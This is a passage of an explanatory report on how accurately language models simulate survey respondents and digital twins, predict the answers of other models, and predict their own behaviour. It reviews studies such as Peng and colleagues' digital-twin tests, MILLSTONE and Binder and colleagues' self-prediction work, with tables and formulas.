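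Electric Twin, another simulation company, reports an accuracy of 95.5%, according to its competitor Artificial Societies. The figure is one minus the mean absolute error, so forecasts missed by an average of 4.5 points per option on survey answers held back from the system. That would be a good result, but even poor forecasts score high on this scale. A forecast of 70/20/10 for a real split of 50/30/20 would score almost 87%. The trade publication CMOtech UK also reported a study in which most of Electric Twin's simulated answers fell within the range of several human panels. The panels differed enough to change a client's conclusions, so a forecast could fall within that range and still be quite inaccurate.

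The company's co-founder, Ben Warner, was more modest about elections, telling the newsletter that other data sources would probably not predict votes better than asking people how they will vote. But he thinks his system would be useful for modelling turnout, which is where Morris believes the 2026 polls went wrong.

Gallup, which sells surveys of people, is also testing simulated respondents with a company called Simile. It compared the simulated answers with those of its own randomly recruited panel and found them close enough to continue testing, particularly on topics similar to those covered in the interviews used to build the simulation. Gallup hasn't yet published error figures. It plans to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from those topics.

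## Simulated individuals and demographic groups

Companies that sell simulated respondents promise more than a national percentage. Their clients also want to know how groups such as young women or rural Republicans will answer, and sometimes how one particular customer will. A simulator can get the national percentage right and still be wrong about every group and individual, because overestimates for some can cancel out underestimates for others.

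### How errors cancel

Suppose two groups each make up half of a population, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. Overall support is 50%. Two simulations could both predict that total while being wrong about the groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Whole population | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Simulation that exaggerates the gap | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |
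| Simulation that erases the gap | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and the simulator's error for that group is $e_g$, the error in the total is

$$E = \sum_g w_g e_g$$

The simulation that exaggerates the gap is 20 points too high for group A and 20 too low for group B, so its total error is $0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 20 = 0$. Comparing its total with a national poll would not reveal these errors, but they no longer cancel when the mix of groups changes. In a district where group A makes up 80% of voters, real support is 56%, but this simulation predicts 68%.

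Errors about individuals cancel in the same way. Morris and colleagues describe an early test in which the model had only demographic descriptions of real people. It misclassified about 20% of those who disapproved of Donald Trump as approving of him. If 55% of a sample disapprove, that error alone adds 11 points to his predicted approval, so the total is accurate only if the model also misclassifies a similar number of approvers as disapprovers. Errors averaged about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 points in small subgroups, though part of any error in a small subgroup is due to chance.

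*Synthetic Sampling Report II*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 adults in a nationally representative survey. The simulation came close on the most common poll questions but failed on most new questions and on subgroups. Switching to GPT-5 and adding information about each person's turnout and attitudes did not reliably help.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulator that receives one real person's earlier answers and then answers new questions as that person. Two people of the same age, race and party have the same demographic description but different earlier answers, so their twins can differ. In principle, this should make simulated people more varied and less stereotyped.

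*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of the idea. It used a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans had each spent almost two and a half hours answering over 500 questions. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning, economic choices and classic psychology experiments. To make a twin, the researchers put one person's complete answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

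They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which they preregistered by publishing their plans before collecting the data. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how likely a person was to apply for a certain job or share a certain article. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart. The studies took place between April and June 2025, so GPT-4.1 can't have memorized the answers.

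Peng and colleagues scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers than other twins.

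| Information about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is 0.119 above the 0.629 for random answers. The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 compared with 14 demographic facts, which could be due to chance. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 a twin's answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

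Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulators given only the demographics might answer 3 for both. The full twins might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly and so raises the correlation, but each answer is still one point off.

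The averages were not very accurate either. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. This gives a respondent worth of at most $1/0.352^2$, or about eight people. The studies averaged about 700 participants, so hundreds of twins, each based on 500 real answers, predicted the average answer no better than eight randomly chosen people would.

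Earlier tests had been more encouraging. The research behind Simile, the company working with Gallup, used two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people to build twins. The twins predicted people's answers on the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers. But that study calculated correlations across questions for each person, so a model scores higher for predicting that nearly everybody trusts nurses more than car dealers. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which is the right test of whether a twin captures what is particular to one person.

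A correlation of 0.20 is also better than it looks, because these outcomes are hard to predict from the 500 answers. Peng and colleagues gave the same answers to an ordinary machine-learning program and also trained it on up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question. Even then, its correlation stayed below 0.29. With the sampling randomness set to zero, the twins matched the program trained on about 180 people, although the twins were given no answers to the new questions. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the results, so much of the limit seems to come from the personal data.

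Predictions were less accurate on contested questions than on average. Correlations were lower on political outcomes and where one answer was clearly more socially acceptable.

### Five ways twins distort people

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person (0.175 of the scale away) than to the person's own answers (0.252).

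Huang and Lee found that matching individuals' answers can conflict with matching the spread of those answers, so low variation isn't always a mistake when the goal is to predict individuals. If predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, squared error is smallest when the standard deviation of the predictions is a fifth of that of the answers.

The second distortion is stereotyping. Twins given 500 answers differed from simulators given 14 demographic facts by only 0.132 of the scale, so the extra answers changed little. Comparing this with the 0.252 for real people is a bit unfair, because people's answers contain random variation that no simulator could match. The two kinds of simulator were also almost equally accurate, which is better evidence that the twins rely mostly on demographics.

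The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. The higher accuracy for moderates may be partly mechanical, since a cautious answer near the middle of a scale is never far from a moderate's answer.

The fourth distortion, ideological bias, pushes many twins in the same direction, so it does not cancel out as errors that differ between groups can. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins expressed more acceptance of algorithms in hiring and more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They also rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A company that used twins to gauge public acceptance of automated hiring would get too favourable an answer, however many twins it used.

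Finally, the twins were too knowledgeable and too rational. On questions with correct answers, they tended to show perfect knowledge where people made mistakes. They also did not show a default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, when the researchers tested it in a new way. They showed a strong effect in a classic, widely published version of the experiment, probably because they were reproducing the published finding. A twin that behaves like a person in a famous experiment may therefore not do so in a new one.

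### Twins with more relevant histories

Personality tests may simply be the wrong information for predicting opinions. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a richer source, the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same randomly recruited Dutch households for years about politics, religion, work, health and family life. They gave three models information about 500 people from before 2023 and compared the predictions with the same people's later answers. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questionnaires:

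| Contents of the prompt | Exact matches with the person | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Personal histories helped, but the background facts alone produced more than two thirds of the improvement in the distribution and slightly more than half of the gain in exact matches. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse. The people answered in 2023 and 2024, so the models may have seen published totals, but that can't explain why information about individuals improved the predictions.

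The twins' answers matched the real distributions most closely on family, religion, and politics and values, and least closely on personality, leisure and social life. Political views are stable, and a panel member's twin often includes that person's earlier political answers. The close match on politics is compatible with the weak political results of Peng and colleagues, who measured whether twins' answers distinguished individuals, not whether they matched the distribution.

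Simulated twins matched people's exact answers least often on the questions where people disagreed most. This is partly unavoidable, because even the best single guess is wrong more often when answers vary more. The twins were also less accurate for people with unusual combinations of answers.

Jia and colleagues then looked at how answers to different questions go together. They grouped the real people and the twins separately into clusters with similar answers, and measured how well the two sets of clusters agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical clusters, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and prompt scored 0.011 or less, and the best scored 0.133. A campaign that used such twins to divide voters into types would find types that hardly correspond to real ones, even if every percentage in its report looked plausible.

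One possible reason is that each simulated person's views are too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites an experiment in which simulated philosophers' answers correlated too strongly across questions. It also cites evidence that real partisans often don't hold a consistent set of party positions.

### Differences between groups

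Pew Research Center published its own test of digital twins on 30 September 2026. The researchers gave language models profile information for each simulated respondent and compared the resulting synthetic surveys with high-quality polls of the public. They also tested questions about current events and factual knowledge, and checked how the results varied by model.

Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew isn't a neutral judge, because it surveys people and considers this essential to measuring opinion, but university researchers have reported the same kinds of error.

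Exaggerated differences and near-universal answers could have the same cause. Suppose a model gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their group. If the majorities of two groups disagree, the simulation exaggerates the difference. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of the other support a policy, the simulation shows 100% and 0%, so a 20-point gap becomes 100 points. If the majorities agree, the simulation erases the difference, so support of 70% and 60% becomes 100% in both groups.

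Real simulators are less extreme, but they make both errors. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) used persona prompts to test three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models either compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions, they erased real differences in access to services while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race.

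Ratto found that the models' answers for groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Bang and colleagues found the opposite when their best model stated percentages for groups directly. The failure in Ratto's study may therefore come from persona prompting, weaker models, or both, though the two studies also used different questions.

The errors were larger for disadvantaged groups, including people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern for education and income. Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by gender, age or household stage, but they didn't compare accuracy by education, income or race, so their findings are compatible with these results. Surveys already struggle to represent several of the groups with the largest errors, and simulators would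 be most useful for those groups.

### Results that repeat but are wrong

Without human answers for comparison, rerunning a simulation to see whether the results hold is a poor check of its accuracy, as an experiment by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr shows. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), from a research centre's newsletter, reports that they repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves with people from an online panel. They also generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model Qwen.

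When a model generated respondents in batches from a single prompt, the results passed 59% of the consistency checks between waves. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. The best method, which first created a varied set of characters and then expanded it into a full sample, passed 86%, almost the same as the 87% for people. However, average agreement with the human answers stayed below 50% under nearly all conditions.

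Repeating a survey reveals random error, and the better methods removed much of it, but an error that a model makes every week looks like a stable finding. Product perceptions and relationships between variables were less stable than demographics and broad preferences, so even the consistency figures overstate how reliable the simulations are for many research purposes. The human sample came from an online panel and the topic was food, so the result is weak evidence of how far such simulations would be from the general public on political questions.

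### Pretesting and early research

Defenders of simulated respondents usually recommend using them to prepare for a survey. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which built simulated respondents for personality tests, proposes using them to try out new questions, plan sample sizes and rehearse the statistical analysis. It rules out using them to make decisions about real people or as the only evidence for a conclusion. It recommends then running a human pilot and a full human study.

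The case for using simulated answers is strongest for rehearsing an analysis, which needs plausible data more than accurate data. A researcher can find a mistake in the analysis code even if every simulated answer is wrong. Planning a sample is riskier, because the number of participants needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of simulated answers is 70% of the real one, the planned study will have only about half the participants it needs. *Beyond Persona Prompting* checked that its simulator's reliability was broadly realistic, so that simulator may avoid this problem, but most of the twins that Peng and colleagues tested would not.

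Simulations can also help a company choose which ideas to test on people. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a comparison of simulated and human answers to 57 surveys on personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, developed by the firm PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive. The models answered in free text, and the researchers matched each answer to a point on a rating scale. The simulated rankings of products by purchase intent agreed with the human rankings about 90% as well as human rankings agree with each other when a survey is repeated. The developers have a commercial interest, but the result is good for this purpose, because choosing the best five of fifty ideas requires only the right order. It doesn't show that the predicted share of buyers is right, or that the method would work on more divisive subjects such as abortion.

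Jia and colleagues support early testing for a different reason, which is that a researcher can partly predict where twins will fail. A statistical model given only the form of the question and the respondent's background correctly predicted in 68.5% of cases whether a twin's answer would match the person's. Always guessing a match would have been right about 53% of the time. Twins were least likely to fail on yes-or-no questions and those with few options.

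Simulated respondents seem poorly suited to finding confusing questions, the traditional purpose of pretesting. Respondents with perfect knowledge won't be confused by a term that the public doesn't understand. When Morris and colleagues asked simulated Americans whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, the simulation produced almost no "don't know" answers and put the wrong side ahead.

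Experience with human studies doesn't make up for this. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of their experiments for both humans and twins. The 95% confidence interval of their predictions contained the size of the effect on humans in all five experiments, but the size of the effect on twins in only two.

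## Predictions of what other models will answer

Language models can also predict how other language models will answer. These predictions are easy to check, because putting a question to a hundred models takes far less work than putting it to a thousand people. The difficulty of the task depends on how much the models' answers differ. If they all answered alike, any model could predict the others perfectly by giving its own answer.

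### Where models agree

Models give very similar answers when asked to make trivial choices. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 95 categories and, in a separate prompt, to "pick a word". Each model answered every prompt up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% of those for tools. On 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had lists of human answers.

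A model that guessed another model's tree by naming its own would therefore be right about nine times in ten, since $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$. On the "pick a word" prompt, the same method would work about one time in five. Knowing which words are common in English would help much less. Parikh calculated that drawing from the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would give the models' most common answer an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%.

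Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions with an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and had mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

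Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of all wrong answers to a question fell on one option, 20% on a second and 10% on a third, two independent models would pick the same option 54% of the time when both were wrong ($0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2$). Part of the 60% may therefore reflect badly chosen options or mistakes in the answer key more than similarity between models.

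More accurate models agree more on their errors. In the regression Kim and colleagues fitted to the 71 models, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. Tempting wrong options could also explain some of this agreement, if the strongest models miss mainly the questions with the most misleading options.

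*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found similar overlap in forecasts of world events. On 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1. Much of the 0.77 could therefore come from the outcomes, which are the same for all three models.

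### The dispute over the "hivemind"

Agreement is harder to measure when models write freely. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity using an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is identical. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the responses seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models from different companies independently converge on the same ideas.

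In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed the evidence for convergence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of responses to unrelated requests, which are very low. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, the level taken as the main sign of convergence, so answering the same request in a similar style can produce a high score. Still, the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some convergence remains under the stricter comparison.

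Schaeffer and colleagues did not find the same two groups when they had a language model label what each of 750 new responses compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses and weavers in 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets. In the original team's shared responses, which came from 43 open models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried.

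The reanalysis does not settle whether models are more alike than people, because neither team collected human responses to the same requests. Still, when one answer dominates and many others are rare, the dominant answer is easy to forecast and the rare ones are hard. Parikh's census is better evidence of convergence because it counts exact words and includes a human comparison, but it covers only choices that nobody argues about.

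### Where models differ

The results are very different on contested issues. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models to choose a side on 107 American controversies from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's debate website. They wrote six neutral wordings of each issue, varying the phrasing and the order of the two positions, and repeated each wording 15 times. Five models answered the whole set.

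On 26 issues, the share of answers in favour differed by less than 10 percentage points between any two models. On 12 issues, it differed by more than 80 points, and the other 69 fell in between. These are some of the widest gaps:

| Issue | Highest share in favour | Lowest share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the US penny | 100% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Sanctuary cities | 100% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 2% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
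| Gun control | 99% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 14% (Claude Opus 4) |
| School uniforms | 100% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 17% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Teacher tenure | 100% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 17% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

Some of these gaps come from refusals rather than differences of opinion. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83% of its replies. When it did answer, it favoured gun control about 86% of the time, which is close to Claude 3.5 Haiku's position. The gap on reparations for slavery also shrinks when refusals are excluded. By contrast, the gap on sanctuary cities is between two models that rarely refuse anything. A forecast for a group of models has to count refusal as a separate answer, because otherwise refusals will look like opposition.

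The wording of a question also affects the measured shares. Several are 83.3% or 16.7%, five sixths and one sixth, which suggests that a model gave one answer to five wordings and the opposite answer to the sixth. On medical marijuana, the average over all five models was 83.3% in favour, and the models were nearly unanimous. Either one wording led every model to reverse its answer, or the answers to that wording were recorded backwards. Such an error can move a share by 17 points, too little to create a gap of 80.

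Models divide on different issues than people do. The five models were almost unanimous in supporting medical aid in dying and voting rights for people with felony convictions, but they split over the penny. All five also answered every time that AI is good for society, while Americans lean the other way in the polls that Roser compared. Using human polls to predict models' answers would therefore overestimate disagreement on some issues and underestimate it on others.

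The models in *MILLSTONE* date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also disagree. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models on 100 moral scenarios, and all five gave the same verdict on 79. Most of the other 21 were philosophical disputes, either familiar ones such as torturing a suspect to find a ticking bomb or new ones such as editing the genes of embryos. On more ordinary moral questions, models can agree more than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same ethical label 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the human annotators.

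### Why shared facts don't produce shared opinions

Models from different companies learn the same facts because their training texts mostly agree on those facts and every company rewards correct answers. Models face no comparable pressure toward one position on sanctuary cities, because the training texts contain both sides and each company makes its own choices about tone, values and when to refuse.

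Small differences can then become large ones. Suppose two models lean slightly in opposite directions on an issue, giving "yes" a probability of 55% and 45%. Post-training tends to concentrate a model's answers. If it sharpened them as much as a temperature of 0.1 would, the odds of "yes" for the first model would rise from $0.55/0.45$ to

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{10} \approx 7.4$$

which is a probability of 88%. The second model's would fall to 12%, so a gap of 10 points would become one of 76. The process that makes each model repeat itself can therefore drive models apart on a contested question, while on trees it drives them all to "oak". This is only an illustration, since post-training does much more than sharpen. But it shows why a forecaster may find the divided issues so hard: it would have to know which side of the line each model's slight preference falls on.

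Models can also agree on the relevant facts but interpret the question differently. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), nine models scored political actors on a scale from −10 to 10, including on their stance toward "the regime". Their scores for Ennahda, a Tunisian party, split into two clusters about fifteen points apart, so an average of the two would not describe any of the models. The models agreed about what the party had done but disagreed about which constitutional order "the regime" meant.

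*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison. It estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation in behaviour is specific to the individual model. The share was about 4% for which subjects are hard for a model and about 97% for how it acts in agentic tests, where it carries out tasks with tools. Neither extreme was for contested opinions, so *MILLSTONE* is more direct evidence about them. Still, it would be a mistake to infer from shared errors on exams that models will share a position on gun control.

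### Asking models about other models

*Consensus is Not Verification*, by Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing forecasting directly. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions, 25 times each at two levels of randomness. They also asked the models, "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" The set had 100 questions about facts, 100 about common sense, 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (a very difficult test of expert knowledge), and 100 about events after the models' training data ended.

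The predicted percentages closely followed the models' actual votes, but the models' confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to whether those answers were right. The contrast was clearest for future events, where the models' accuracy was 49% to 53%, no better than chance, but their answers were positively correlated and they could largely predict one another's guesses. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that predicting what others will say and recognising what is true are separate abilities.

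The researchers tried five ways of combining models' answers, including one based on how popular each model expected an answer to be, and none reliably improved on a single reply. They conclude that polling models doesn't reveal the truth. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests treating agreement between models as a possible warning that a question needs checking.

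Some of the contrast comes from how the questions were chosen. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that leading models had failed, so it's not surprising that most models gave the same wrong answer and predicted that others would too. The accuracy of the predictions is also hard to judge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues show it in charts without giving a correlation, and the chart that compares predicted with actual agreement has one point per model for each set of questions. A model could do well on that chart by predicting high agreement on every question, even if it couldn't predict which questions would divide models.

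A bigger problem is that a model can make accurate predictions without any information about other models. If models usually agree, it can predict that the others will give its own answer. Models can agree even without shared knowledge. In another experiment, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models a random string of characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. No option was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35.

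A model that assumed other models shared its views would predict badly on the issues that divide models in *MILLSTONE*. Under that assumption, Llama 3.1 405B would expect every model to support sanctuary cities, and Gemini 2.0 Flash would expect almost none to. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used only questions with correct answers, so their results don't show whether either model would avoid this error on contested questions.

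### Forecasters built for one model

Researchers can train a model specifically to predict another model's answers. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, did this for two small open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The forecaster reads the reasoning and answer from one attempt at a problem, then predicts either how likely the model is to give the same answer if it starts again or how much each part of the question influenced the answer. The paper measures influence by how often the answer changes when a part is removed.

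Levy and colleagues trained a copy of the target model to predict the target's results on questions about mathematics, logic and factual claims. For training data, they ran the target ten times on each question and ten more times on each version with a part removed. The trained forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same attempts without special training, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their computing power.

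A much stronger model therefore isn't automatically a good judge of what a weaker one will do. Levy and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning contains patterns that reveal its future behaviour but that an ordinary reader misses. The forecaster did worse when they removed the reasoning from its input or started from a model with randomised weights. The method is also limited because the forecaster must start as a copy of the model it predicts, and outsiders can't copy the leading commercial models.

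The measured accuracy is probably an underestimate, because each prediction is compared against only nine other runs. If the model's true rate of repeating an answer is 50%, the rate observed in nine runs will typically be off by about 17 points ($\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 9} \approx 0.17$), and even a perfect forecaster couldn't predict that noise.

Neither prediction depends on whether the answer is correct, so the method should carry over to contested questions that have no answer key. Nobody seems to have tried it on such questions. It would only predict how one model's answers vary, so covering a group would require a separate forecaster for each model.

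Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used a simpler method that does not require access to a model's weights. They tested whether a single number, interpreted as how strongly a model believes something, can predict its answers to many different prompts. Their 1,500 cases concerned whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would give the higher result. Models answered 16 prompts about each case, giving a probability for some and a decision, such as whether to test the patient, for others.

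Their forecaster is a statistical formula. If $z$ is the model's inferred belief, between 0 and 1, the probability that it says yes to decision $j$ follows

$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

$\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ come from the model's answers on other cases. Together they set the belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply it switches. Suppose the model switches at a belief of one third and its inferred belief is 40%. It will order the test 57% of the time if $\beta_j = 1$, and 81% of the time if $\beta_j = 5$. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models switch more sharply, which makes them easier to predict.

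For the most capable models, the formula ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get half right. It explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. It also worked well on a subject left out of the fitting, though much less well for weak models.

These figures are high, but the formula needs the model's answers to other prompts about the same case. This is closer to using one poll answer to predict another than to predicting the model's opinion before asking it anything. The cases also all have a true answer, such as whether the patient is ill. A view on reparations may depend on several values at once, which one number might not capture.

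Predicting each language model well doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a group, particularly when the models influence one another. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, fitted statistical models to groups of language models that exchange opinions. Including the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of an individual's next opinion in all 16 settings with public data, but better individual predictions didn't always improve predictions of the group's average. A forecast several steps ahead builds on earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate.

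### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked a model to predict how the answers of many models will split on contested questions, and then checked the predictions. The experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher would put a few hundred contested issues to, say, 60 models from at least ten companies, using several wordings and counting refusals separately. Other models would forecast the results. Some of the issues and some of the 60 models should be newer than the forecasters, so that the forecasters could not have already read those results.

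The request has to say exactly what to predict. If half of all answers are "yes", every model may be undecided, or half the models may always say yes and the other half always no. Let $p_m$ be the share of model $m$'s answers that are "yes", and $\bar{p}$ the average over $M$ models. The total variation then splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (p_m-\bar{p})^2$$

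Answers can vary within a single model and between models. Asking what percentage of models "will answer yes" mixes the two. A better request would ask for the average share of yes answers and the number of models that lean each way. It should also ask how likely the forecast is to be within ten points of the result, since earlier studies of opinion forecasts left that out. The average should give each company equal weight, or a company with twenty versions of one model would dominate it.

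Predicting an equal share of models for each answer would be too weak a baseline here. A forecaster should also do better than assuming that every model will answer as it does, or that each model will answer as older models from the same company did. The second assumption could be hard to beat. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same side on every issue it tested, while no other two models did. The researcher should report results for divided and near-unanimous issues separately, because a forecaster that only repeats its own view will score very well on the near-unanimous ones.

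A second round of predictions could test whether forecasters learn about the group from its earlier answers. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) used a suitable format for a different task, predicting which of six models had answered correctly. The forecaster saw the results of each set of 25 questions before predicting the next set. On contested questions, improvement between rounds would show whether seeing a few real answers helps as much as it did in forecasts of human polls.

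The most revealing comparison would be between forecasts from models that disagree on the question itself. If one model supports sanctuary cities and another opposes them, but both predict that about 60% of models will be in favour, their forecasts must rest on something other than their own views. If the first predicts 95% and the second 10%, each forecast probably just reflects the model's own view.

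## Predictions models make about their own behaviour

A model's forecasts of its own answers are easy to check. The model doesn't normally remember its other conversations, so it can't base these forecasts on what it did before. It has to use either general knowledge of how AI systems behave, which any other model could use equally well, or something particular to itself. Much of the research on self-prediction aims to determine which of the two a model is using.

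### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most later work responds to. They described a prompt to a model and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character. Models did poorly without training on this task. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour raised accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

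Binder and colleagues also trained a different model on the same records to predict the first model's behaviour. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, by about 17 percentage points. Because both had trained on the same records, the researchers took this gap as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an observer of its behaviour lacks. They then changed a model's behaviour with further training, and its predictions moved toward the new behaviour, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the records. The method worked for simple properties of short answers but failed on more complex tasks.

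Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour depended on training. According to a reply in the online discussion of the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Llama 70B predicted GPT-3.5 better than GPT-3.5 predicted itself without fine-tuning. GPT-4 was only slightly better at predicting itself than other models were.

### Similarity as a rival explanation

A model may simply be good at predicting models that resemble it. Since it resembles itself most, it could outpredict the other model in Binder and colleagues' test without any access to its own workings. A fairer test would compare its predictions with those of a near-copy.

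*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tests whether models consult their own probabilities when asked about language. The 21 open models studied included near-copies of one OLMo model, which differed only in the random numbers from which training began. For pairs of sentences, the researchers measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model consults its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match a near-copy's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better the more alike the two models were, and they matched its own probabilities about as well as that trend would predict. A second experiment, on which word comes next, gave the same result.

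This could explain the 17-point advantage without privileged access, but the explanation is unproven. The models had no training in self-prediction, and the questions were about good English rather than the models themselves. The decisive test would be to train a near-copy of the first model on that model's records and check whether the advantage disappears.

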